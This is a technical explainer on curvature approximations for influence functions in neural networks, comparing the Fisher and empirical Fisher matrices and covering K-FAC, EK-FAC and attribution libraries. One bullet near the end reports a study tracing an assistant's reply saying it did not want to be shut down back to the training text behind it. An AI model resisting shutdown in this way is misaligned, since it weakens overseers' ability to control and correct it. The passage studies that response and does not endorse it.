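Both matrices are averages of outer products. The outer product of a gradient g with itself, ggᵀ, is the matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the j-th entry of g times the k-th. Write gᵢ(y) for the gradient of the loss on training input xᵢ when its label is y. The Fisher matrix F averages over labels y that follow the model's own prediction for xᵢ, while the empirical Fisher F̂ uses the label yᵢ in the training data:

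F = (1/n) Σᵢ E[gᵢ(y)gᵢ(y)ᵀ], F̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ(yᵢ)gᵢ(yᵢ)ᵀ.

Suppose a binary classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.9. Its output error is −0.1 if the label is 1 and 0.9 if the label is 0. The Fisher matrix weights the squared errors by the model's probabilities, which gives 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. The empirical Fisher uses the observed label, which gives 0.01 or 0.81, so it is too small or too large by a factor of nine. At a probability of 0.99, the factor is 99. At 0.5, the squared error is 0.25 for both labels and the two matrices agree.

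Despite its name, the empirical Fisher F̂ is not a sampling estimate of F. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) points out that this is because the training labels do not come from the model. Many statisticians also use "empirical Fisher" for F itself, since F averages over the observed inputs instead of their unknown distribution. A method's formula is therefore a better guide than the name to what the method computes.

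### Why the Fisher matrix equals Gauss-Newton

The identity holds when the loss is a negative log-likelihood, ℓ(u, y) = −log p(y|u), and the outputs u are the natural parameters of an exponential family. This means that

log p(y|u) = u·T(y) − A(u) + log h(y),

where T(y) is some summary of the label, h does not involve u, and A(u) makes the probabilities sum to one. Softmax cross-entropy has this form, with T(y) the one-hot vector for the label. So does the squared loss ½(u − y)², which is the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian with mean u and variance 1, up to a constant.

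The term u·T(y) is linear in u, so only A contributes second derivatives. The matrix Cᵢ of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs is therefore ∇²A(uᵢ), whatever the label. The gradient on example i is Dᵢᵀe, where e is the output error, and the derivatives Dᵢ do not depend on the label either. Taking them outside the expectation gives

F = (1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢᵀ E[eeᵀ] Dᵢ.

It remains to show that E[eeᵀ] = Cᵢ. Differentiating −log p twice with respect to the outputs gives, for any label,

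Cᵢ = eeᵀ − ∇²p/p.

When we average over labels with the model's own probabilities, the p in the denominator cancels, so the last term becomes the second derivative of the sum of p over all labels. That sum is always 1, so its second derivative is zero. This leaves E[eeᵀ] = Cᵢ, so F = G.

For softmax, both sides equal diag(π) − ππᵀ, where π is the vector of predicted probabilities. With two classes this reduces to p(1 − p), which gives the 0.09 in the example. For the squared loss, both sides are 1. The term ∇²p/p cancels only when averaged with the model's probabilities, so it remains for F̂, which uses one label per input.

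Because F = G, the argument from the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) also applies to the Fisher matrix, but not to the empirical Fisher F̂, which depends on the training labels.

Changing the code for F̂ to estimate F only requires sampling a label from the model's prediction before computing the gradient. Kunstner and colleagues note that one sampled label per input gives an unbiased estimate with the same amount of computation as F̂. Computing Dᵢ once and taking the expectation exactly takes less computation than drawing many labels per input, because each draw repeats the most computationally intensive step. Some implementations use the model's most likely label instead of a sampled one, which can make the estimate badly wrong. For squared loss, the most likely label is the prediction itself, so every gradient is zero. In the two-class example, using the most likely label gives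 0.01 every time instead of an average of 0.09.

### When the training labels are good enough

F̂ approaches F if the training labels are distributed like samples from the model. According to Kunstner and colleagues, this requires the model to be well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true label distribution for every input. It also requires enough data, relative to the model's capacity, for training to recover those parameters. Under these conditions, F̂ converges to F at the minimum as the number of examples grows, and both converge to the Hessian.

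With two classes, if the model predicts p and the true probability is p*, the average squared error differs from p(1 − p) by (p* − p)(1 − 2p). A model that predicts 0.9 where the truth is 0.8 has an average squared error of 0.17 instead of 0.09, so even with unlimited data F̂ overestimates the curvature there by a factor of nearly two.

A model can be accurate and still be misspecified. Kunstner and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to 1,000 points from two Gaussian classes. Logistic regression implicitly assumes that both classes have the same covariance. When the covariances were equal, F̂ was close to F at the minimum and the classifier was 73% accurate. When they differed, accuracy was at least 85%, but F̂ approximated the curvature poorly.

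A deep network is flexible enough to represent almost any distribution of labels, but this flexibility also means it needs more data. A network that can memorise its training set has much smaller errors on the training labels than on new ones, so the training labels no longer look like samples from its predicted distribution.

### How squared errors distort a score

The effect on influence scores is clearest in linear regression. If the prediction is θx, an example contributes x² to G and e²x² to F̂, where e is its error. An example with an error of 0.1 therefore contributes a hundredth as much to F̂ as to G, and one with an error of 2 contributes four times as much. Since G is the exact Hessian for a linear model, this rescaling is entirely distortion.

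If the squared errors are unrelated to the inputs and average σ², F̂ is about σ²G. Using F̂ in place of G then divides every score by about the same number, which doesn't affect the ranking. The ranking can change when some directions in parameter space have larger errors than others.

In this example, a model has two weights. Half the training examples have input (1, 0) and errors of ±0.1, and the other half have input (0, 1) and errors of ±2. The query is the sum of the two weights, so q = (1, 1). The diagonal entries of G are both ½, and those of F̂ are 0.005 and 2. The table gives the scores of an example with error 0.1 and one with error 2 for several amounts of damping.

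| Damping λ | G, error 0.1 | G, error 2 | F̂, error 0.1 | F̂, error 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 3.3 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.067 | 1.3 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.0095 | 0.19 | 0.010 | 0.17 |

Removing the example with error 2 actually shifts its weight 20 times as far as removing the other example shifts its own, and G gives that ratio at every λ. Without damping, F̂ ranks the two examples in the opposite order. Each training gradient is proportional to the error, and F̂ divides it by the average squared error in its direction, so the score is proportional to one over the error. An outlying group of examples, or a cluster of mislabelled preference pairs, therefore raises the curvature estimate in its own directions and lowers its own scores.

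Damping corrects the order here, but only when λ is large enough to outweigh F̂. At λ = 10, the scores from F̂ are close to q·g/λ, the inner product of the two gradients divided by a constant. The inner product ranks these examples correctly because G scales both directions equally. On Koh and Liang's handwritten digits, however, it gave many training images scores with the wrong sign.

### A model that fits its training data

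Suppose further training shrinks every error by a factor of ten while the derivatives of the outputs stay the same. With squared loss, G does not change, but F̂ shrinks by a factor of 100. Since the Hessian approaches G as the errors vanish, F̂ approximates the Hessian worst when G is most accurate.

Scores computed with G shrink tenfold, as the training gradients do. Undamped scores computed with F̂ grow tenfold, even though each example now has less effect on the model. Fixed damping keeps the scores finite, but F̂ + λI approaches λI as the errors shrink. If an eigenvalue of G is 0.5 and the errors are all 0.01, the matching eigenvalue of F̂ is 0.00005, and a λ of 0.01 is 200 times larger. The resulting score is effectively a gradient inner product, even though the user believes it corrects for curvature.

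For a classifier the contrast is weaker, because G shrinks too. When the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.999, the example's weight is about 0.001 in G and 0.000001 in F̂. Any fixed λ eventually dominates both matrices, but it dominates F̂ much sooner.

Self-influence, the score of an example against its own loss, fails in a different way with F̂. Suppose the n training gradients are linearly independent, which is possible when the model has more parameters than examples. If we invert F̂ with the pseudoinverse and no damping, every example has a self-influence of exactly n, whether its label is right or wrong. If we use G instead, with a single output and squared loss, self-influence is n times the squared error, so mislabelled examples can stand out. A little damping helps F̂ considerably. With damping λ and orthogonal gradients, self-influence becomes n‖g‖²/(‖g‖² + nλ),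 which rises with gradient size and levels off at n.

Language models trained for about one pass over their text are further from this regime, because they cannot predict most next tokens with certainty. Models fine-tuned for several epochs on a few thousand examples are much closer to it.

### What carries over from optimisation

Kunstner and colleagues studied natural gradient descent, an optimiser that multiplies each gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix. They found that replacing F with F̂ often made the optimiser worse on simple regression and classification tasks. On a housing-price regression, some of the steps computed with F̂ pointed almost opposite to those computed with F, but on one classification dataset the two agreed well.

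Much of their case against F̂ concerns early training, when the model's predictions are unrelated to the labels. This objection mostly doesn't apply to influence scores, which use the parameters at the end of training. Defenders of F̂ expect it to match F at that stage, but the conditions for that match are demanding.

They also show that far from the minimum, steps computed with F̂ have sizes almost inversely proportional to the gradient, so the user has to retune the step size. Multiplying all influences by the same positive factor doesn't change their ranking, but it makes predictions of how much the query will change wrong. In the table, however, the inverse scaling was applied separately to each direction, which reversed the order.

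Kunstner and colleagues' most general objection is to the claim that F̂ is itself a kind of Gauss-Newton matrix, and it applies fully here. To get a Gauss-Newton matrix, we write the loss as an outer function of an inner one and treat the inner one as linear in the parameters. For G, the inner function is the model's output. For F̂, it is the probability of the correct label, and the outer function is −log. This split is legitimate, and F̂ would be the exact Hessian if that probability were linear in the parameters. But the dropped term includes the slope of the outer function as a factor, and the slope of −log is never zero for a probability. With squared loss and a perfect fit, the dropped term is the entire Hessian. Kunstner and colleagues propose that the definition of Gauss-Newton should require that the slope can reach zero, which would exclude F̂.

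They do offer a possible reason why optimisers based on F̂ often work. F̂ is still the covariance of the individual gradients, so multiplying by its inverse shortens steps in directions where the gradients are noisy. This reason does not apply to influence scores, which estimate how the minimum moves when a training example is removed and involve no noisy step to shorten. But the covariance view suggests that q·F̂⁻¹·g can be read as the similarity of two gradients relative to their spread across the training set. That similarity could help find related examples even if it does not predict the result of retraining.

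### Sampled against given labels in diffusion models

*Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct test of the two matrices for attribution. A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. Its network learns, under squared loss, to predict the noise added to an image, and that noise is the training label. A label sampled from the model is the network's prediction plus fresh Gaussian noise.

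They trained a network with 38.3 million parameters on 5,000 photographs of cars and horses, then measured the linear datamodelling score (LDS) by retraining on random halves of the data. Neither full matrix would fit in memory, so they used K-FAC and EK-FAC, which approximate each one layer by layer. Each method has variants for layers that apply the same weights at many positions in an image. "Expand" treats the positions separately, while "reduce" sums over them first. The table gives the LDS at the best damping and, in brackets, at a default damping of 10⁻⁸.

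| Approximation | Labels sampled from the model | Labels from the data |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, expand | 26.7% (26.2%) | 25.2% (24.8%) |
| K-FAC, expand | 20.6% (20.4%) | 17.6% (17.6%) |
| K-FAC, reduce | 7.5% (6.8%) | 6.2% (0.6%) |

Sampled labels did better in every row, but at the best damping the gain was only 1.3 to 3 percentage points, and each figure has a standard error of 0.7 to 0.9. Switching from K-FAC to EK-FAC gained 6 to 8 points, and switching from reduce to expand with K-FAC gained 11 to 13. Retraining a single model on each subset and using its result as the prediction scored 50.3%, far above all these methods.

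This result is less unfavorable to F̂ than the regression example would suggest, probably in part because of K-FAC. K-FAC averages the inputs to a layer and the errors at its output separately, then combines the two averages, so an example's squared error no longer multiplies that example's own input. In the two-weight regression above, K-FAC turns F̂ into 2.005 times G, which restores the correct ranking. The experiment is good evidence that the label source matters little once K-FAC averages this way, but weaker evidence about F̂ in other forms.

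The expand variant also avoids the low rank of the original F̂. The loss on one image is an average over many noise levels and many draws of noise. The original F̂ averages the gradients before taking one outer product per image, so its rank is at most 5,000 in a space of 38.3 million dimensions. The expand variant takes the outer products before averaging. Combining data labels with reduce stays closer to the original F̂, and its LDS fell to 0.6% at the default damping.

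The same issue arises with language models, because a document's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients. If we sample a label independently at each position, the cross terms between tokens average to zero, so the expected matrix is the same whether we sum the token gradients before or after taking outer products. If we use the labels in the data, the cross terms generally remain, so F̂ depends on whether an "example" means a token or a document.

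Mlodozeniec and colleagues also compared their method with TRAK, which uses F̂ with random projections. TRAK often failed completely when the damping was too small and lost accuracy when the damping was not tuned to the problem. With EK-FAC and sampled labels, almost any sufficiently small value worked. We would expect this difference if F̂ has many eigenvalues close to zero, but the two methods also compress the matrix differently, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the labels. Whatever the cause, TRAK's sensitivity to damping is a practical drawback, since tuning the damping against the LDS means retraining the model many times.

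### The Approximate Fisher Influence Function

Lev and Wilson (2024), in *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function*, give a theoretical basis for replacing the Hessian with the Fisher matrix. They use F as defined here, which averages over labels drawn from the model's predictions. They call it "approximate" because it uses the observed inputs instead of the full input distribution.

They bound the distance between the estimated parameters after removing one example and the parameters that retraining would give. Collecting their constants into A and B, the bound has the form

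A/n² + B·Ē/n,

where Ē is the sum of the sizes of the output errors over the training set. Earlier bounds for the exact Hessian have terms like the A/n² part. The other part is the price of dropping the residual term R, and B contains a factor for how sharply the outputs curve, as in the bound on ‖H − G‖. It vanishes when the model fits every example exactly. But Ē is a total, so if the average error stays the same as the dataset grows, Ē grows in proportion to n and this part of the bound does not shrink.

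The assumptions are also restrictive, because the loss on each example must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Neural networks do not satisfy this. Neither does linear regression with two or more weights, because a single example constrains only one direction. Adding a quadratic penalty to each example's loss would fix the linear case. For networks, Lev and Wilson instead appeal to the PBRF and suggest that their conditions may hold locally.

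Their experiments compare F with the Hessian:

- **Fairness:** on three tabular datasets with two-layer networks, they estimated which training examples made the model less fair and removed their effect by applying the estimated parameter change. Both matrices improved fairness by similar amounts without much loss of performance, and F was faster.
- **Cross-validation:** they predicted the loss on held-out data for a network with 30,000 hidden units, leaving out 6,000 examples at a time. With almost no weight decay, the Hessian gave unstable and sometimes invalid estimates. Estimates from F followed the trend of the test loss and took about half the time.
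- **Attribution:** on photographs of planes and cars, both matrices picked the same most influential training images for the hardest test images. The scores differed by less than 20% of the largest influence.

The attribution test shows that two estimates agree, but it doesn't check either by retraining. The cross-validation test is more informative because it compares against the real test loss, and its result fits the concern about negative and near-zero eigenvalues in the Hessian. The three tests support the Fisher matrix over the Hessian, but none includes F̂, so they don't show how much worse the empirical version would have been.

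Multiplying F by a vector is faster than multiplying the Hessian by one because it avoids second derivatives of the network. It takes one forward-mode and one backward-mode differentiation, which Lev and Wilson estimate require about three times the computation of running the model once. A Hessian-vector product requires about four times the computation of a single run.

### The case for reusing gradients

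An influence calculation needs the gradient of every training example anyway. Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) observe in *Generalized Group Data Attribution* that this takes a forward and a backward pass for each example and is a bottleneck separate from inverting the Hessian. The empirical Fisher, F̂, requires only these gradients, so a program can compute them once, store them, and use them both to build the matrix and to score new queries as they arrive. Sampled labels would need a second backward pass per example, and the resulting gradients couldn't be used for scoring.

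F̂ also works with any differentiable loss, including those that do not correspond to a probability model and so have no Fisher matrix. It has no negative eigenvalues, and the user does not have to know which parts of the network are outputs.

These advantages are real, but they save only a limited amount of compute. The extra pass for F is needed only once for each trained model, and a random subset of the training data may be enough to estimate the matrix. Reusing gradients also requires storing them. At one byte per number, the gradients of 5,000 images for the diffusion network above would fill about 190 gigabytes, so reuse usually depends on heavy compression. Kunstner and colleagues conclude that F is the safer choice in almost all cases, and suspect that people avoid it mainly because software libraries make it inconvenient.

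For someone who has stored only gradients, a check that needs only forward passes can reveal the worst cases. With cross-entropy, the check compares the average squared length of the output error under the training labels with its expected value if labels were drawn from the model's predictions, which is the average of 1 − Σₖπₖ². If the first number is far below the second, the model has fitted its training labels more closely than its predicted probabilities imply, and F̂ will understate the curvature. Similar averages are less conclusive, because errors that are too large in some directions and too small in others can cancel, as they could in the two-weight regression.

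## Splitting the matrix by layer: K-FAC and EK-FAC

Sampling labels from the model makes the Gauss-Newton matrix G easier to estimate but no smaller. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its part of G has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries and would take up about 1.1 petabytes. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) ignores curvature between layers and approximates the curvature within each layer as a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, which reduces the storage for this layer to 134 megabytes. Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) adds a second pass over the data to correct some of the error that the Kronecker product introduces.

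### Dropping the blocks between layers

If we group the parameters by layer, G becomes a grid of blocks. Let Dᵢₖ be the derivatives of the outputs on example i with respect to the parameters of layer k. The block for layers k and l is then

Gₖₗ = (1/n) Σᵢ DᵢₖᵀCᵢDᵢₗ,

where Cᵢ again holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. When k and l differ, the block measures how similarly the two layers move the model's outputs. Its entries are large if a small change to one layer has much the same effect across the training set as a small change to the other, and near zero if the two effects are unrelated.

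Setting the blocks that link different layers to zero lets us invert each layer's own block separately. With L layers of equal size, inversion takes L² times fewer operations. The influence score also becomes a sum of one term per layer, so we can see how much each layer contributes to it.

The two-weight network f = w₁w₂ shows how splitting by layer can distort influence scores. Each weight is its own layer. At w₁ = w₂ = 1, both have the same effect on the output, so all four entries of G are 1. The split drops the off-diagonal entries and leaves the identity matrix. The curvature along (1, 1), the direction of every loss gradient, falls from 2 to 1, so scores roughly double when damping is light. The curvature along (1, −1) rises from 0 to 1, which makes a flat direction look well constrained. In a product of ten weights, the scores would be ten times too large. Multiplying every score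 by the same factor doesn't change their ranking, but in a real network the layers overlap more in some directions than in others, so the ranking can change.

Hong and colleagues review what is known about when these blocks are small. For networks with one hidden layer and cross-entropy loss, the off-diagonal terms contain the factor p(1 − p), where p is a predicted probability. Training pushes p towards 0 or 1, so the terms shrink. Squared loss has no such factor, and the terms generally persist. In a more recent theory of linear models and networks with one hidden layer at random initialisation, the off-diagonal blocks become negligible relative to the diagonal ones under both losses as the number of output classes grows, and a language model has tens of thousands of classes.

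Neither result shows that the blocks between layers are relatively small in a trained transformer. Hong and colleagues caution that this evidence concerns networks with a single hidden layer and may not extend to deeper ones. The cross-entropy argument is also incomplete because in G the matrix Cᵢ multiplies the blocks within layers too. All the blocks therefore shrink as predictions become confident, and those between layers need not become small compared with those within layers. The result about many classes does compare the two kinds of block, but it describes a network before training, while influence scores use the parameters after training.

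### The K-FAC algorithm

Within one layer, let a be the vector of input activations and s the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient of the weight matrix is the outer product saᵀ. Written as one long vector, it is the Kronecker product a ⊗ s, which lists every product of an entry of a with an entry of s. The layer's block of G is the average of the outer product of this vector with itself, which rearranges to

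E[aaᵀ ⊗ ssᵀ] ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ssᵀ] = A ⊗ S.

The expression on the left is exact. The approximation treats activations and output gradients as independent, so that the average of a product equals the product of the averages. For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, A is M × M and S is P × P. (To include a bias, append a 1 to a.)

The algorithm has two stages. The first three steps run once per model, and the last three run once per query:

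1. Run the model on training inputs, sample labels from its predictions, and backpropagate. Record a and s at each layer.
2. Average the outer products aaᵀ and ssᵀ to get A and S.
3. Compute the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of both matrices, A = Q_A Λ_A Q_Aᵀ and S = Q_S Λ_S Q_Sᵀ.
4. Arrange the layer's part of the query gradient as a P × M matrix V, and rotate it to Q_Sᵀ V Q_A.
5. Divide the entry in row j and column k by σⱼαₖ + λ, where σⱼ and αₖ are the matching eigenvalues of S and A.
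6. Rotate back by multiplying by Q_S on the left and Q_Aᵀ on the right.

The inner product of the result with a training example's gradient gives the layer's contribution to the score. The rotations are easy to get backwards. The matrix form of steps 4 to 6 in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* has its transposes swapped relative to the paper's definition of the eigenvectors.

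Without damping, we could skip the eigenvectors, because the inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹. But A ⊗ S + λI is not a Kronecker product, so we use the eigenvectors to add λ to each eigenvalue exactly. Some implementations instead add damping to A and S separately. This damps a direction more heavily if one of its two factors has a large eigenvalue, so the scores differ from those computed with λI.

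For the layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the storage at four bytes per number is:

| Matrix | Numbers stored | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| The layer's weights | 16.8 million | 67 MB |
| Full block of G | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 million GB |
| K-FAC | 33.6 million | 134 MB |
| EK-FAC | 50.3 million | 201 MB |

Inverting the full block would take on the order of 5 × 10²¹ operations, while each of K-FAC's two eigendecompositions takes on the order of 4,096³, or 7 × 10¹⁰. The four matrix multiplications for the rotations in steps 4 and 6 together take about as much arithmetic as running 5,500 tokens forwards and backwards through the layer. EK-FAC stores M/P + P/M + 1 numbers for each weight, so layers that are far from square need relatively more memory. A square layer needs 3 numbers per weight, and one with four times as many outputs as inputs needs 5.25.

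### Where independence fails, and what EK-FAC corrects

Suppose a layer has one input and one output, so it has one weight, and the training set has two examples. The true curvature is the average of a²s² over the two examples. K-FAC approximates it by multiplying the average of a² by the average of s², while EK-FAC estimates the average of a²s² directly.

| Activations | Output gradients | True curvature | K-FAC | EK-FAC |
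|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

In the first row, the example with the large activation also has the large gradient. The true curvature is (4 × 4 + 0)/2 = 8, but K-FAC gives 2 × 2 = 4, which doubles every undamped score. In the second row, the weight has no effect on the loss for either example, so the curvature is zero. K-FAC still gives 4, because both averages are the same as in the first row. With λ = 0.1, the correct calculation multiplies a gradient by 10, and K-FAC multiplies it by 0.24.

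Both patterns can occur in real networks. Hong and colleagues give the examples of parameters that rarely activate and rarely receive large gradients, and inputs that produce both large activations and large errors. The second row would arise if an input were active only when the units it feeds were switched off.

To get its direct estimate, EK-FAC makes another pass over the data after step 3. It computes each example's gradient for the layer, rotates it as in step 4, squares every entry and averages the squares over the examples. Step 5 then divides by these averages plus λ instead of by σⱼαₖ + λ. The averages are the block's true diagonal entries in the rotated coordinates, so no other set of eigenvalues would give the approximation a smaller total squared error.

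The rotation itself stays the same, however, and a wrong rotation can leave EK-FAC no better than K-FAC. Take a layer with two inputs and one output, and two training examples. The first has activations (2, 1) and output gradient 1, and the second has activations (2, −1) and output gradient 0. With a semicolon between rows, the true block and its approximation are

G = [2, 1; 1, 0.5], K-FAC = EK-FAC = [2, 0; 0, 0.5].

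The average of aaᵀ is diagonal because the off-diagonal terms of the two examples cancel, so K-FAC uses the coordinate axes as eigenvectors. The true eigenvectors are (2, 1), with curvature 2.5, and (1, −2), with curvature 0. EK-FAC re-estimates the diagonal entries, but they were already correct, so its approximation is the same as K-FAC's.

Suppose the query gradient is (1, −2) and a training gradient is (2, 1). They lie along different eigenvectors of G, so the true score is zero for any damping. With λ = 0.1, EK-FAC instead gives 2/2.1 − 2/0.6 ≈ −2.4.

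Other Kronecker methods choose the rotation differently. Shampoo, originally an optimiser, averages VᵀV and VVᵀ over the weight gradients V instead of averaging activations and output gradients separately. In this example, the average of VᵀV is G itself, so Shampoo's rotation with EK-FAC's correction would be exact. The choice may also matter in practice. For a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the package page of EleutherAI's attribution library, *Bergson*, lists a linear datamodelling score (LDS) of 0.454 for EK-FAC and 0.517 for eigenvalue-corrected Shampoo, with non-overlapping 95% intervals. This is one model on one dataset, so it doesn't establish that Shampoo's rotation is better in general. Researchers disagree about how much of K-FAC's error the eigenvalue correction removes in trained networks, and whether removing it improves attribution.

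### One layer, many tokens

A transformer applies the same weights at every token, so the weight gradient for a sequence of T tokens is the sum Σₜ sₜaₜᵀ, whereas K-FAC's derivation assumed a single outer product. In a thesis, Eschenhagen adapted K-FAC to linear layers that share weights across positions. The "expand" variant treats every position as a separate example and averages aₜaₜᵀ and sₜsₜᵀ over all positions. The "reduce" variant first averages the activations and sums the output gradients over the sequence, then takes one outer product of each.

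For one weight and a two-token sequence, the exact contribution to the curvature is (a₁s₁ + a₂s₂)². The table compares it with the two variants.

| Activations | Output gradients | Exact | Expand | Reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

If the two output gradients are equally likely to have the same sign or opposite signs, the exact average is 2 for either pair of activations, and expand is right. Reduce is exact when the activation is the same at every position, but it estimates zero curvature when the activations cancel. This may partly explain why reduce did so much worse than expand in the diffusion-model experiment.

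Expand fails when the terms for different tokens are correlated. If all T terms are identical, the true curvature is T times as large as it would be for independent terms. That factor is 512 for a typical training sequence in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. The researchers expect the correlation to vary by direction, in which case no single scaling factor would correct every direction. For example, the terms may be nearly independent between tokens in directions that represent grammatical roles, but correlated across a whole document in directions that represent its topic.

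The gradients sₜ at different positions can remain correlated even when labels are sampled independently. Independent sampling makes the errors at different output positions uncorrelated, but attention carries the error on one token back to many earlier positions, so the gradients at those positions depend on the same error. Independent sampling removes the correlation only in layers with no attention after them.

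The paper combines expand with the eigenvalue correction. It fits A and S as if the tokens were independent, then estimates the eigenvalues from whole-sequence gradients, summing over tokens before squaring. The eigenvalues therefore account for correlations between tokens, although the rotation does not.

The loss in these calculations must also be the sum over tokens, but many training scripts use the mean. Taking the mean over T tokens divides the gradient by T, so the curvature estimate, which uses the squared gradient, is divided by T². The curvature of the mean loss is smaller only by a factor of T. The estimate is therefore too small by a factor of T, and a fixed λ damps it T times as heavily as intended.

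### Sampled or given labels

For a language model, sampling labels means drawing a next token from the model's prediction at every position and computing the loss against those tokens. Estimating G correctly requires keeping the real text as the input at every position, rather than feeding the sampled tokens back into the model.

The software library curvlinops offers four choices for K-FAC:

- the exact calculation, which needs one backward pass per model output and so tens of thousands for a language model;
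- labels sampled from the model, which is the default;
- labels from the data, which gives a factored empirical Fisher;
- an identity matrix in place of S, which needs only forward passes.

All four use the same A because activations do not depend on the labels. In the earlier regression with errors of ±0.1 and ±2, K-FAC computed with data labels still ranks the two examples correctly because it averages errors and inputs separately.

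EK-FAC loses that advantage because its second pass squares whole gradients, which combine each example's error with its own input. In the same regression, EK-FAC with data labels exactly reproduces the empirical Fisher and its reversed ranking. This is a reason to sample labels for the eigenvalue pass even if data labels seem good enough for A and S. In the diffusion-model experiment, though, sampled labels improved EK-FAC only slightly, so the choice may matter little in practice.

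### EK-FAC on models of up to 52 billion parameters

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, by Roger Grosse, Juhan Bae and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, applied EK-FAC to four pretrained transformers with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest models in earlier influence studies had 300 million. The calculation covered only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately between the attention layers, and held the attention, embedding and normalisation parameters fixed. The researchers justify this by saying that MLP layers contain most of a transformer's parameters and that earlier work had located factual knowledge there. They acknowledge that excluding the other parameters probably misses some influence.

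Each layer had its own damping, set to a tenth of the layer's mean eigenvalue. For the 52-billion-parameter model, A and S were each split into two diagonal blocks, which halved the memory for these matrices. In tests on the 810-million-parameter model, this kind of split only slightly lowered the correlation with full EK-FAC.

They validated the scores against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) instead of against retraining. The small-scale tests used regression datasets, two sets of small greyscale images and the CIFAR-10 photographs, with 500 random training examples per query. EK-FAC correlated with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA, the standard iterative solver, and both did better than a plain inner product of gradients. EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster over several queries, because LiSSA starts again for each one. The results were similar on the 810-million-parameter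 model with five queries, although they could only approximate the PBRF for that model, by running many training steps.

This is good evidence that EK-FAC computes roughly what LiSSA computes, with far less computation. It is weaker evidence about the larger models, which had no such test. Like any comparison with the PBRF, it also does not show what retraining without the top-ranked documents would do.

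Once the inverse took little computation, computing the training gradients became the bottleneck. Doing this for the whole pretraining corpus would have required as much computation as pretraining. The researchers tried preselecting 10,000 sequences per query by keyword overlap, but this misses examples that are related in meaning but share few words with the query. As an alternative, they computed each training gradient once and scored it against many queries together. To fit hundreds of queries in memory, they compressed each layer's processed query gradient to a matrix of rank 32, with negligible error in the scores. For most experiments they scanned at least 10 million sequences, a fraction of the corpus.

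The main findings concern how the models generalise:

- **Scale:** for an assistant's reply that it did not want to be shut down, the top sequences for the 810-million-parameter model mostly shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a crew prepares to leave behind a computer that may be lonely.
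- **Concentration:** in the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence (here, the effect of adding a sequence), depending on the query. Even so, no single sequence explained a response.
- **Layers:** influence was spread about evenly across the network on average. The middle layers accounted for the more abstract connections, and the top and bottom layers for connections closer to the wording.
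- **Word order:** a training sequence had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. For a translation from English to Mandarin, reversing the order of the languages in one training text cut its influence from 0.116 to 0.030.

EK-FAC scores split exactly by layer only because EK-FAC ignores the blocks between layers, so the even spread across layers does not rule out strong interactions between them. The researchers also note that G cannot represent learning that requires nonlinear coordination between several weight matrices. A model might learn to generalise across word orders in that way during training, and the scores would miss it.

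### Libraries and recent studies

Most users now run these methods through a library. Kronfluence, a PyTorch package, implements K-FAC and EK-FAC for linear and convolutional layers, including the weight matrices in attention and MLP layers but not embeddings or normalisation. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) report in *Bergson* that Kronfluence can handle models up to the size of LLaMA-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Their own library, also called Bergson, comes from the research group EleutherAI and is designed for larger models and training sets. EleutherAI advertises runs on models with more than 70 billion parameters, spread across several machines.

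Bergson makes it easy to change the curvature matrix while keeping the rest of the calculation fixed. Its documentation, *Influence Functions & Preconditioners*, lists K-FAC, EK-FAC, Shampoo and the plain second moment of the gradients as options of a single command. EK-FAC's accuracy depends heavily on the setup, so such a comparison is worth running. Quirke and colleagues report an LDS of 0.257 for GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, averaged over 50 queries and checked against 400 retrained models. The 0.454 on the package page comes from a separate run with the same model and corpus, so the gap doesn't measure progress in the algorithm. EleutherAI also warns that scores for tiny models are sensitive to damping, and that leaving damping untuned can lower the LDS.

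In the most encouraging recent test, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used Kronfluence to study how small language models learn grammar. They trained five models of about 67 million parameters on Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they ranked the training sentences with damped EK-FAC, dividing each score by a measure of the size of the training gradient. They then set aside sentences that directly contained the phenomenon, removed the 60,000 highest-ranked of the rest (about 2.5% of the corpus) and retrained from scratch. For every phenomenon in every model, accuracy on held-out sentence pairs fell further than after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, with a median extra drop of about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences most similar in vocabulary lowered accuracy less, so the EK-FAC rankings reflected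 more than shared words.

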